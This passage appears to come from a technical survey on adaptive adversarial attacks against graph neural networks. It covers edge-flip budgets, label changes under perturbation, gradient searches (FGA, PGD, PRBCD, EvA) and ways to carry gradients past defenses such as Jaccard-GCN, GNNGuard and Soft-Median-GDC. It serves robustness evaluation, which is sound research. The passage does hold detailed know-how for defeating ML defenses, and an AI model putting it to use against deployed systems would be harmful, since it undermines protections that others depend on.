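For local attacks, the budget is usually a share of the target's degree (its number of links). A budget of 70% allows seven flips for a node with ten links. Mujkanovic and colleagues used budgets of up to 200% and chose 120 targets per data split, 20 from each of six groups with degrees from 1 to 25. With these relative budgets, attacks succeeded about equally often on nodes of low and high degree. A fixed number of flips would have made the low-degree nodes look much weaker. Nettack's original budget, the degree plus two, has this effect because it allows three flips for a node with one link but only 22 for a node with 20.

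*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) roughly classifies a local budget as small to moderate if it is at most half the target's degree, and as large if it is between half the degree and the full degree. Its adaptive attacks consistently beat Nettack at small to moderate budgets, where the choice of links matters most.

A global budget alone does not stop the attacker from concentrating flips on a few nodes. On Cora ML, where the average paper has about four links, 253 flips could replace every neighbor of dozens of papers. The attacker can add a limit for each node,

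$$\sum_j |A'_{ij} - A_{ij}| \le \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ might be half the degree of node *i*. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a practical reason for such limits. A model trained on attacks without them learned to ignore the graph almost completely, because the attacks could rewire whole neighborhoods. The limits also make the search harder. After each step, a gradient attack has to return to the set of permitted graphs, and finding the nearest permitted point is difficult when every node has its own limit. Attacks therefore use a shortcut, accepting flips in order of their gradient and skipping any that would exceed a limit.

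The range of budgets should extend low enough to show where a defense starts to fail. The strongest global attacks on SVD-GCN brought its accuracy on Cora ML below 24% with a budget of 2%, or 101 flips. An evaluation that started at 5% would not have shown where the accuracy fell. Large graphs may also call for small budgets. On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links pushed the accuracy of undefended GNNs below 60%, roughly what a model achieves without the graph.

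At the other extreme, the adaptive test in *RGDM* used a budget of 25%. On Cora ML this would be 1,267 flips, enough to change at least one link of every paper. A result at one large budget doesn't show how the defense performs at smaller ones. Covering the whole range takes little extra compute with a greedy attack, because its first 50 flips are also its attack for a budget of 50, whereas PGD has to run again for each budget.

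The upper limit of the global budget range should depend on the budget at which ignoring the graph becomes the better option. The RAUC measure takes this point into account.

### When a flip changes the correct answer

A more basic objection to large budgets is that changing enough of a node's links may change its correct class, since the links are part of the evidence for that class. For example, a paper whose citations all lead to computing papers may really be a computing paper. An attack on an image leaves its content unchanged, so a new prediction is clearly a mistake. With a graph, it is hard to tell by looking whether the correct class has changed.

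Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured the problem on artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes in two classes. To match a citation graph, they set the chance of a link at 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, so a typical node had about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other. Because they knew exactly how the graphs were generated, they could calculate the most probable class of any node before and after an attack. They added links between each test node and nodes of the other class, and counted how often the most probable class changed.

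The result depends on how informative the features are. The columns show three settings, each labeled by the best accuracy any model could reach from the features alone.

| Links added to the node | Features alone: 68% | Features alone: 93% | Features alone: 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
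| Its degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

In the first setting, Nettack's original budget is large enough to change the correct class of nearly every node. Links matter a lot in citation graphs, so the first column probably describes them better than the last. However, real graphs have more classes, and there is no known formula for a node's correct class.

A model that keeps its old prediction after the correct class has changed is making a mistake, but the usual measure counts this as robustness. Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness. The extreme case is a model that ignores links, because no edge flip can change its predictions. With weak features and a budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against an attack that linked targets to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% against Nettack.

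Mujkanovic and colleagues nevertheless limited only the number of flips. The main alternative in the literature was Nettack's rule that an attack must preserve the degree distribution. They rejected this rule because the degree distribution is just one arbitrary property of a graph, and because it describes the whole graph and has no clear connection to the class of any one node. They also regarded the rule as a weak extra defense, since earlier experiments had shown that it barely weakens attacks. Limiting only the number of flips also keeps results comparable with most studies of attacks and defenses, including those of the seven defenses, which do the same.

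These are good reasons to reject that particular rule, and Gosch and colleagues agree that it does not ensure the correct class stays the same. Repeatedly swapping the endpoints of randomly chosen links can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree. But these reasons do not resolve the objection, which applies to any limit that only counts flips. Local results at budgets of 100% or 200% of the target node's degree therefore call for caution, because a defense that fails there may be responding correctly to the changed links.

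Comparing a defense with an undefended GCN is safer. Gosch and colleagues found that accounting for label changes did not affect the ranking of models under a strong attack, but could alter it considerably under a weak one. This is another reason to use adaptive attacks.

Label changes also cannot explain the worst failures. With accuracy below 24%, SVD-GCN misclassified more than 1,500 of the 1,988 test papers in Cora ML. The 101 edge flips changed the links of at most 202 papers, so most of the misclassified papers had the same citations as before.

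## Searching for edge changes with gradients against a trained model

Trying every edge flip on Cora ML takes 3.1 million runs of the model for each edge the attacker changes. A single gradient computation estimates the effect of all these flips, which makes global attacks practical. All the searches below are evasion attacks, so the model's parameters stay fixed.

### How a gradient ranks flips

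The attacker treats each entry of *A* as a number that can vary and computes how the attack loss responds to it:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Since $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ change together, each pair of nodes counts once. A positive gradient means that more weight on the link would raise the loss. An absent link can only gain weight and a present link can only lose it, so the estimated rise in the loss from a flip is

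$$s_{ij} = (1 - 2A_{ij})\,g_{ij}$$

The attacker therefore adds absent links with large positive gradients and removes present links with large negative ones. Ranking links by gradient size alone would be a mistake, because it could select an absent link with a large negative gradient, which can't be removed. *ATEX-CF* (2026) states the rule for the margin, where the signs are reversed, so the attacker adds the link with the most negative gradient or deletes the one with the most positive. One of the first gradient attacks on graphs, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), used the sign to decide whether to add or delete a link.

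In the four-paper graph, let the loss be the negative margin of paper 1. The gradients on the clean graph and the actual effects of the flips are as follows.

| Flip | Gradient of the loss | Estimated rise in the loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1–4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Remove 1–2 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Add 2–4 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Remove 2–3 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Add 1–3 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.26 |

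The gradients rank the changes correctly but misstate their sizes. They make adding 1–4 look more than three times as harmful as removing 1–2, when it is only about 1.2 times as harmful. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the normalization shifts as a link gains weight. For the link between papers 1 and 4, the gradient is 0.81 when the link is absent, 0.45 at half weight and 0.29 at full weight. Its average over the interval is 0.48, which is the actual rise. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots curves like this for real candidate edges. The curves are smooth, but the gradient at the start is too high for some edges and too low for others, so the paper's attack accounts for how the gradient varies along the interval.

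Gradients also don't capture interactions between edge flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges for which flipping both moves the loss in the opposite direction from flipping either one alone.

### The Fast Gradient Attack

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) is the simplest way to use the ranking. It computes the gradient once, on the clean graph, and makes the Δ highest-ranked flips together. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend it for prototyping, because testing an idea about a defense takes only one gradient computation. As a final attack, it was weak on every model they tested except SVD-GCN.

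One likely reason is that FGA doesn't update the scores as it flips edges. If a paper is close to the decision boundary, dozens of new links to papers on other topics may each have a high score, because any one of them would change the paper's label. FGA adds them all, though the first was enough. A greedy attack avoids this by recomputing the gradient after every flip, which takes 253 gradient computations on Cora ML for a 5% budget. It still can't undo an early flip that turns out to be a poor choice.

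With a budget of one flip, FGA is identical to the greedy attack and has little disadvantage. Ngo and colleagues attacked single nodes of the Cora citation graph with one flip each, using a surrogate model to choose the flips. Against an undefended GCN, FGA caused 27.9% of the targets to be misclassified and PGD 29.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A baseline that picks links from node degrees and features, without gradients, caused 13.2% to be misclassified.

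### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced a search that can revise its earlier choices. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), gives every candidate edge a flip weight $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The relaxed graph is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

A flip weight of 0.3 adds 30% of an absent link or takes away 30% of a present one. A GCN accepts such fractional links without modification. The attack then works as follows:

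1. Set all flip weights to zero, or to some other starting point.
2. Compute the attack loss on the relaxed graph and move the weights a small step in the direction that raises it, $p \leftarrow p + \alpha_t \nabla_p \ell_{\text{attack}}$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate.
3. Replace the result with the closest set of weights that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most Δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
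5. Treat each weight as the probability of making that flip, draw several graphs at random, and keep the strongest one within the budget.

Step 3 is the projection. If the weights fit the budget after clipping to the range from 0 to 1, nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the projection subtracts the same number μ from every weight and then clips:

$$p_k \leftarrow \min\left(1, \max(0,\; p_k - \mu)\right), \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \sum_k p_k = \Delta$$

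Suppose there are four candidate edges, the budget is 1, and a gradient step has produced the weights (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1). They add up to 2.1. Subtracting 1/3 gives (0.567, 0.367, 0.067, −0.233), and clipping the negative weight to zero gives (0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0), which adds up to 1.

The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. In this example, 18 halvings determine μ to within 0.00001. Dividing the excess of 1.1 equally among the four weights would not work, because subtracting 0.275 from each makes the last one negative, and after clipping, the total is still too high at 1.175.

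To stay within the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from every positive weight, so a flip keeps its weight only if the gradient continues to push it up. A flip that looked useful early on can lose its weight as other flips gain theirs. This also causes the problem described earlier with losses that ignore misclassified nodes.

The attack has to keep link values fractional while it optimizes and convert them to 0 or 1 only at the end. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a link that starts at 0. A gradient step might raise its value to 0.2, but rounding would return it to 0 and erase the progress. The paper says standard PGD rounds at every step, but the method of Xu and colleagues samples discrete graphs only after the last step.

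In the 2019 experiments, PGD caused more misclassifications than a greedy attack on the same fixed GCN. With a budget of 5% of the links, the share of misclassified test papers on Cora rose from 18.2% to 25.2% under the greedy attack and to 28.0% under PGD. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it rose from 28.9% to 34.6% under the greedy attack and to 36.0% under PGD. Mujkanovic and colleagues later found that PGD almost always produced the strongest global evasion attack across their seven defenses and the undefended GCN.

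A greedy attack is sometimes stronger than PGD, however, so it is worth running as well. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, where each search used a loss that suited it, a greedy attack on 10% of the links lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to 0.641, compared with 0.662 for PGD.

### From fractional links to a real graph

PGD optimizes over relaxed graphs that the attacker cannot use, and the best of these can be much more harmful than the best real graph. This difference is called the relaxation gap. In the four-paper graph, paper 1 changes its label once the link to paper 4 reaches a weight of about 0.77. With ten separate copies of this graph and a budget of eight flips, giving each of the ten links a weight of 0.8 uses the whole budget and misclassifies all ten copies of paper 1. Eight whole flips can change only eight labels, because each copy needs its own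 flip.

Drawing graphs at random finds good real graphs near the relaxed solution, although it cannot close the gap. In the example, each draw includes each of the ten links with probability 0.8. Some draws exceed the budget with nine or ten links, and others contain fewer than eight. With enough draws, the attacker will find a graph with exactly eight, the best any real attack can do here.

The number of draws matters more when the most harmful flip has a low weight. With the projected weights from before, (0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0), a single draw makes no flip 26% of the time, one flip 50% of the time, and more than the budget allows 24% of the time. If the third flip is the most harmful, a draw contains it alone only 1.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues drew 20 graphs and rejected those over the budget, which gives a 31% chance of trying this flip alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues used 100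 graphs that all met the budget, which raises the chance to 91% if the attacker redraws every graph that exceeds it.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* recommends monitoring the error that the relaxation introduces, which the attacker can do by comparing the loss on the relaxed graph with the loss on the best sampled graph. If the relaxed graph's loss is high but the sampled graph's loss is barely above that of the clean graph, the attack works only with fractional edges. Drawing more samples may help, as may a greedy attack, which flips whole edges at every step.

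### Settings and stalled searches

For PGD on the undefended GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues used 200 steps, 100 samples and a base learning rate of 0.1. Xu and colleagues also used 200 steps, but with a learning rate of $200/\sqrt{t}$ at step *t*. The two learning rates are hard to compare because the right step size depends on how the code scales the loss and its gradient. Each defense needs its own tuning, and a poor learning rate can easily make a fragile model look robust.

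Even a tuned search can stall, meaning that the loss stops rising although stronger attacks exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe several remedies.

The first is gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. It helps when a defense occasionally produces enormous gradients. Suppose a numerical error adds 50 to the last of the weights (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1). With a budget of 1, the projection then returns (0, 0, 0, 1), which erases the weights the search had built up for the other three flips. If the attacker limits the gradient's length to 1 and uses a learning rate of 0.1, no weight can rise by more than 0.1 per step.

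Another remedy is to restart the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. This helped against ProGNN, where PGD sometimes failed to reach a high loss. Restarts multiply the running time, but the runs are independent and can be done in parallel.

The attacker can also start from a perturbation that worked on another model. Starting with all weights at zero, as Xu and colleagues suggest, sometimes kept the search from converging. For Soft-Median-GDC, Mujkanovic and colleagues started PGD from a strong perturbation of an undefended GCN. This probably helps because a median changes little when the first few hostile neighbors are added, and the gradient is more informative once several are in place. If the search finds nothing better, the attacker can still use the original perturbation.

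These remedies apply to attacks through the training process as well, where stalling is more common.

### Graphs too large for a dense search

PGD needs a flip weight and a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority that aren't linked. This is no problem on Cora ML, but the arXiv citation graph from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of large test graphs, has 169,343 nodes and therefore about 14.3 billion pairs. Storing only its links takes 23 megabytes, but *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* calculates that a full adjacency matrix would take 115 gigabytes, before counting gradients or the model's own calculations. An attack of this kind needs around 20 gigabytes even on PubMed, a citation graph with only 19,717 nodes.

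The paper's solution is projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which applies PGD to a small, changing set of candidate edges:

1. Draw a block of *b* random pairs and give each a flip weight of zero. All other pairs stay as they are in the clean graph.
2. Take a gradient step on the weights in the block and project them onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with positive weights and replace those at zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the weights are positive, replace the lower half of the block instead.
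4. After a set number of steps, stop replacing pairs and continue to optimize the final block with a falling learning rate.
5. Draw discrete graphs from the weights and keep the strongest.

The memory needed for the search now depends on *b* instead of the number of pairs. The block must be at least as large as the budget to hold enough flips to use the whole budget. The projection also sets weak candidates to exactly zero, which frees their places for new ones. A greedy version, which flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block, also works with blocks smaller than the budget.

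This works on a graph like arXiv even though a block of one million pairs is only 0.007% of the total, and 200 completely new blocks would cover only 1.4%. Across those blocks, each node would appear in about 2,400 of the sampled pairs. An attacker who wants to link a paper to one on a different topic usually has thousands of suitable partners, so finding the best one may matter little. On small graphs, PRBCD was about as strong as the dense search over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, block size mattered more, though additional steps could make up for a small block. Training a GCN on arXiv and attacking it, with 500 steps for each, took less than two minutes in total on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

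PRBCD also works as a local attack. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, it changed the predictions for 92% of the targets on arXiv when it attacked a GCN directly. SGA, which searches on a simplified GCN and considers only a small part of the graph, changed 58%. When the simplified GCN was itself the model under attack, the rates were much closer, at 91% for PRBCD and 83% for SGA. Much of PRBCD's advantage on the ordinary GCN therefore seems to come from searching on the same model it attacks.

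*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses the block search in attacks that combine poisoning and evasion. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to graphs in which two nodes can share several edges. In this version, each block contains a limited number of edges and, for each edge, a limited number of nodes the attacker could redirect it to.

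### A filter that looked robust on arXiv

Mujkanovic and colleagues used PRBCD to check whether their findings also held on a large graph, arXiv. Its papers have continuous features instead of lists of words, so the researchers replaced Jaccard-GCN's filter with one that deletes links between papers whose features have low cosine similarity, and called the result Cosine-GCN.

Against a non-adaptive attack, Cosine-GCN appeared somewhat robust, as Jaccard-GCN had on the smaller graphs. The researchers then ran PRBCD on the defended model with a block of one million node pairs. The attack replaced weak candidates in the block for 200 steps, then kept the final block fixed for another 50. Under this attack, Cosine-GCN was slightly less accurate than the undefended GCN.

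The search avoided the filter without any special handling. If the filter would delete the link between a pair of nodes, that pair has a zero gradient, so its weight stays at zero and PRBCD soon replaces it with another pair.

The experiment used a single random seed, so the small deficit compared with the undefended GCN may be due to chance. The more important result is that the defense lost its apparent advantage, which matches the pattern on the smaller graphs.

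### What gradient searches still miss

More computation does not necessarily make a gradient search much stronger. Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PRBCD's block size on PubMed from 500 to 4 million pairs and, separately, increased the number of steps, but neither change noticeably improved the attack. Their evolutionary search, EvA, kept improving with larger populations and more generations. They suggest that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima, where no small change to the weights raises the loss, even though a different set of flips would.

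The results for single targets fit this explanation. PRBCD was better with a budget of one flip, where flips cannot interact, but EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips per target, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes of Cora ML and EvA on two. For global attacks, EvA's lead depended on the budget. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, changing 1% of the links reduced accuracy to 77.3% with PRBCD and 72.9% with EvA, while at 10% the accuracies differed by less than two points.

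EvA is effective partly because it narrows its choice of candidate edges. It changes its sets of flips mainly by inserting edges that touch a targeted node the model still classifies correctly. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, this lowered accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 48.3% when the inserted edges could be anywhere in the graph.

On large graphs, it helps to split the target nodes into groups and attack one group at a time, giving each a share of the budget and starting from the graph as modified so far. On arXiv with a 5% budget, this lowered accuracy under EvA from 65.2% to 51.6%. It also strengthened PRBCD more than using the largest block that fit on one graphics card did. Dividing the targets is therefore worth trying before looking for a larger machine when an attack reaches the memory limit.

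EvA runs the model on every set of flips in every generation, which takes a long time if the defense is slow. But it uses only the model's outputs, so it also works where gradients are zero or missing. It was stronger than PRBCD against Soft-Median-GDC too. However, it needed a budget of at least 20% of the links near the attacked nodes to push the defense's accuracy below that of a model that ignores the graph, compared with about 5% for an undefended GCN.

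## Getting gradients past edge pruning, thresholds and robust aggregation

PGD and PRBCD need far fewer model runs than EvA when the defense has a usable gradient, but filters, thresholds and robust averages often block it. To use a gradient search against such a defense, the attacker has to change how the search treats the blocking step, then test the resulting attack on the unchanged defense.

### Four ways to treat a blocking step

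| Option | Model that makes predictions during the search | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the search to flips that pass the step | Intact defense | Intact defense |
| Remove the step | Defense without the step | Defense without the step |
| Replace the step with a smooth version | Defense with the smooth version | Defense with the smooth version |
| Substitute only the gradient | Intact defense | Defense with a stand-in for the step |

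Restricting the search suits a step whose effect on each flip the attacker can work out beforehand, such as a fixed filter.

The quickest fix is to remove the step that blocks gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this is safe when the component makes the search harder but barely helps the defense, and that it is effective for thresholds that leave many candidate edges without a gradient. The risk is that the search finds edge flips that work only when the step is missing.

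A smooth replacement keeps more of the defense's behavior. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, it should match the original model whenever every link is 0 or 1, have a gradient almost everywhere, and add little memory or running time. Some models attacked in that paper use the shortest-path distance between nodes, which changes in whole steps as links are added. The replacement gives a link of weight *p* a length of 1/*p*. A full link then has length 1 and an absent link is infinitely long, so distances stay the same when every link is 0 or 1. If two nodes are three steps apart, a direct link of weight 0.25 has length 4 and changes nothing, while one of weight 0.5 shortens the distance to 2. SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation needs a different replacement.

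The last option changes the gradient but not the predictions. A step that outputs 1 if its input is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is infinite, so no useful gradient gets through. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compares solutions to this problem for training networks with units that output only 0 or 1. One of them, the straight-through estimator, copies the gradient at the unit's output to its input. This estimate is biased, but it gives the search a direction. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers also use the name for a different estimator, derived for units that are 0 or 1 at random. An evaluation should therefore describe its estimator as well as name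 it.

Athalye and colleagues turned the idea into a general attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defense processes an image *x* with a function *g* and classifies the result with *f*. If *g* changes the image only slightly, its derivative is roughly 1, and the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

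The attacker runs the image through the whole defense, computes the gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original. If *g* changes its input more, BPDA uses the derivative of another smooth function that resembles *g*. The method also helps when an exact gradient exists but takes too much computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) includes an example in which the defense cleans images by removing noise in many steps. When computing the gradient, the attack treats the whole process as if it returned the image unchanged.

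Keeping the real step in the forward calculation often matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack failed completely against one image defense and was many times less effective against another. Even with the real step in place, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more iterations.

The straight-through estimator can mislead on graphs because a filter that deletes few existing links, and so seems safe to ignore when computing gradients, may delete far more of the links the attacker wants to add. In the four-paper graph, the Jaccard filter leaves all the existing links in place but deletes the link between papers 2 and 4 whenever the attacker adds it. The estimator would still give that absent link a gradient of 0.07, as if there were no filter.

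Whichever option the attacker uses, the final test has to run the complete defense, with every filter, threshold and original setting restored. With PGD, the attacker can run the complete defense earlier, to score the final sampled graphs. This takes little computation and requires no gradient, and it helps the attacker select flips that work against the full defense over those that relied on a missing step.

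Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search still lacks useful gradients, including a gradient-free probe succeeding, a one-step attack beating an iterative one, and a larger budget doing no more damage. If any of these signs persists after the attacker changes the step that blocks gradients, the change probably hasn't solved the problem.

### Jaccard-GCN: a zero gradient that is correct

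The Jaccard filter compares the words of two linked papers. Let $M_{11}$ be the number of words that both papers contain, $M_{10}$ the number found only in paper *u*, and $M_{01}$ the number found only in paper *v*. The similarity is

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

Take a vocabulary of six words and two papers with these features:

$$u = (1,1,0,1,0,0), \qquad v = (1,0,0,1,1,0)$$

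They share two words, and each has one word that the other lacks, so $J_{u,v} = 2/4 = 0.5$. The formula leaves out the two words missing from both papers. Otherwise, most papers in Cora ML would look alike, because they lack most of the 1,433 words. A third paper *w* = (0,0,1,0,0,1) shares no words with *u*, so $J_{u,w} = 0$ and the filter deletes any link between them.

This link has a zero gradient, like the one between papers 2 and 4 in the earlier example. No edge flip elsewhere in the graph can change the words in *u* or *w*, so the zero is correct on every graph in Φ(*A*). It is also correct for such a link already in the clean graph, because deleting the link again has no effect.

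The attack therefore has to search only among the node pairs that the filter keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not need to change their gradient attacks to handle the filter, as long as the gradient calculation included it. They had to exclude the deleted pairs explicitly in Nettack, and did the same in Greedy Brute Force only to save time. Their global attacks on Jaccard-GCN were weaker when they did not restrict the search this way.

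The restriction does little to hinder the attacker, even though the filter did well in its original tests. Wu and colleagues tested four attacks on 40 target papers in Cora ML. Without the filter, at most 2.5% of the targets kept their correct label. With it, between 60% and 77.5% did, though the filter removed only links with a similarity of exactly zero. They inferred that the defense did not depend on the specific attack, because all four attacks favored similar kinds of edges. However, none of the four attacks accounted for the filter when searching for edges to change.

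The filter does much less against global attacks, even those not designed to evade it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* ran PRBCD on an undefended GCN with a budget of 10% of the links in Cora ML, then applied the modified graph to other models. Accuracy was 0.645 for the GCN and 0.667 for Jaccard-GCN. Many of the harmful links probably joined papers with at least one word in common, since two papers on different topics can easily share a general term.

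### GNNGuard: a cutoff that the attack can move

GNNGuard's original results were strong as well. In a test by Zhang and Zitnik on the Cora graph, Nettack left a GCN with 25% of its targets correctly classified, compared with 70.5% when they added GNNGuard. The version that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked follows the released code and repeats these steps for every layer:

1. Compute the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ of the current descriptions of nodes *i* and *j*. Multiply it by the link value $A_{ij}$, and set the result to zero if $C_{ij}$ is below 0.1:

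$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\,C_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[C_{ij} \ge 0.1]$$

2. Divide each $S_{ij}$ by the sum $s_i$ of its row, so that the weights around each node add up to 1. If $s_i$ is smaller than a constant ε, divide by 1 instead.
3. Link each node to itself with weight $1/(1+n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of neighbors that survived step 1. Then replace every nonzero weight *w* with $e^w$.
4. Mix the result with the weights from the previous layer, in a proportion learned during training.
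5. Apply the usual GCN normalization and pass the weights to the layer.

Suppose a node has three neighbors with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. Step 1 cuts the third. Step 2 turns the others into 0.625 and 0.375, and step 3 turns these into 1.87 and 1.45. If the third similarity rises from 0.05 to 0.1, that neighbor's weight jumps from 0 to 1.12, about 64% of the most similar neighbor's weight. The gradient at 0.05 is zero, so it does not reflect this jump.

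The attacker can cause such jumps in the second layer, where the descriptions already depend on the links. In the four-paper graph, papers 3 and 4 share no words. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ordinary GCN layer from the earlier example produces the second layer's descriptions. On the clean graph, paper 3 receives only "protein" from its neighbor and paper 4 has only "compiler", so their similarity is still 0. But if the attacker links papers 1 and 3, paper 3's description becomes (1, 0.33), because paper 1 contains both words. The similarity of papers 3 and 4 rises to 0.32, well above the cutoff. A link between them would now count in the second layer, even though its gradient there was zero on the clean graph.

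This suggests treating filters according to whether the attacker can change their inputs. If a filter depends only on data the attacker can't change, its zero gradients are permanent, and the attacker can exclude the links it removes from the search. If it compares learned node representations, the attack can move those representations across the threshold, so the attacker has to let gradients through the filter during the search. The same applies to filters that rank links by graph structure, which the attacker changes directly.

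The rule can give different results for two versions of the same defense. In the GRB and AutoGL ports, a link that fails in the first layer never returns, so the attacker can exclude every pair whose words have a cosine similarity below 0.1. The version above starts again from *A* in each layer, so such a link may still pass in the second.

Getting gradients past the cutoff takes two changes to the code. The released version leaves steps 1 to 3 out of the gradient calculation, which doesn't change its predictions but hides from the attacker how a link affects them through those steps. The attacker has to put these steps back and compute similarities for all pairs of nodes, not just linked ones, because an absent link otherwise has no similarity through which to receive a gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues also stress placing the cutoff so that it doesn't suppress the gradient with respect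 to *A*. One way to do this is to keep the cutoff in the predictions but treat $S_{ij}$ as $A_{ij}C_{ij}$ when computing the gradient, as in BPDA. The search may then put weight on some pairs that never pass the cutoff, which is another reason to score the sampled graphs on the unmodified defense.

#### Small numbers and fractional links

The constant ε in step 2 prevents division by zero, but its original value of $10^{-6}$ is too small for the attack. Suppose a node has no surviving neighbors and two candidate edges, each with a flip weight of 0.0001 and a similarity of 0.5. The two values of $S_{ij}$ add up to only 0.0001, yet step 2 still gives each link about half of the total weight. The derivative of one link's share with respect to its flip weight is then about 2,500, compared with 0.25 if both flip weights were 1. Gradients this large can make the PGD projection erase all the other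 flips.

Mujkanovic and colleagues raised ε to $10^{-2}$ during the attack. The sum of 0.0001 is now below ε, so step 2 divides by 1 and the derivative falls to 0.5. As long as the cutoff is in place, this change affects the model only between real graphs. On a real graph, every link that survives the cutoff contributes at least 0.1 to the sum, so the sum is either zero or at least 0.1, and both values of ε lead to the same division.

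The exponential in step 3 causes a further problem for fractional links. Suppose a node has two neighbors with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker adds a link to another node with a similarity of 0.5. If the new link has a weight of 0.01, its value after step 2 is about 0.006, which the exponential turns into 1.006. A full link would end up with 1.47, so the link with a weight of 0.01 gets 68% of a full link's final value. PGD could therefore appear to do great damage by spreading tiny weights over many candidate edges.

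Multiplying the exponential by the relaxed link value would avoid this. A link with a value of 0.01 would get a weight of about 0.01, while absent and full links would keep their weights from the original defense. The attacker would also need to replace the neighbor count $n_i$ with the sum of the relaxed values of the links that pass the cutoff, because the count jumps by one as soon as a link has any weight. Comparing the loss on the relaxed graph with the loss on the sampled graphs is particularly important if the attacker doesn't make these changes.

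### Soft-Median-GDC: gradients for links that don't exist

Soft-Median-GDC blocks gradients in its preprocessing and again in its layers. It first replaces the normalized adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ with a matrix based on personalized PageRank, a measure of how closely each node is connected to a given starting node:

$$\Pi = \alpha\left(I - (1-\alpha)\hat{A}\right)^{-1} = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\hat{A}^k$$

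The term with $\hat{A}^k$ covers paths of *k* steps, and the constant α, here 0.15, sets how quickly influence fades as paths get longer. Paths of three or more steps account for 61% of the total coefficient weight, so a single flip can affect nodes far beyond the two-step reach of an ordinary GCN.

Keeping only each node's 64 largest entries of Π gives all other entries a zero gradient, although flipping one link might lift an entry into the top 64. The ranking depends on the links, so the rule for filters applies, and the search should run without this cut. Mujkanovic and colleagues give it as an example of a step to remove.

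The layers then combine each node's neighbors with a soft median. Let $h_j$ be the description of neighbor *j*, with *d* numbers in it, and let $m_i$ be the median of the neighbors' descriptions, taken separately for each of these numbers and weighted by Π. Each neighbor gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the median:

$$q_{ij} \propto \Pi_{ij}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_j - m_i\rVert}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

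The weights $q_{ij}$ have the same total as the original weights $\Pi_{ij}$. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the layer discounts distant neighbors. The layer's output is the ordinary weighted sum of a GCN when *T* is very high, and becomes the description closest to the median as *T* approaches zero.

Suppose each description is a single number, *T* is 0.2, and a node has four equally weighted neighbors with the value 1. The attacker adds a fifth neighbor with the value 0. An ordinary average would fall to 0.8, but the soft median falls only to 0.998. The median is still 1, so the new neighbor's weight is only $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ times each existing neighbor's. A new neighbor with the value 0.8 would lower the soft median to 0.983, a shift ten times as large. The attacker therefore gains most by adding a neighbor that differs only moderately from the existing ones.

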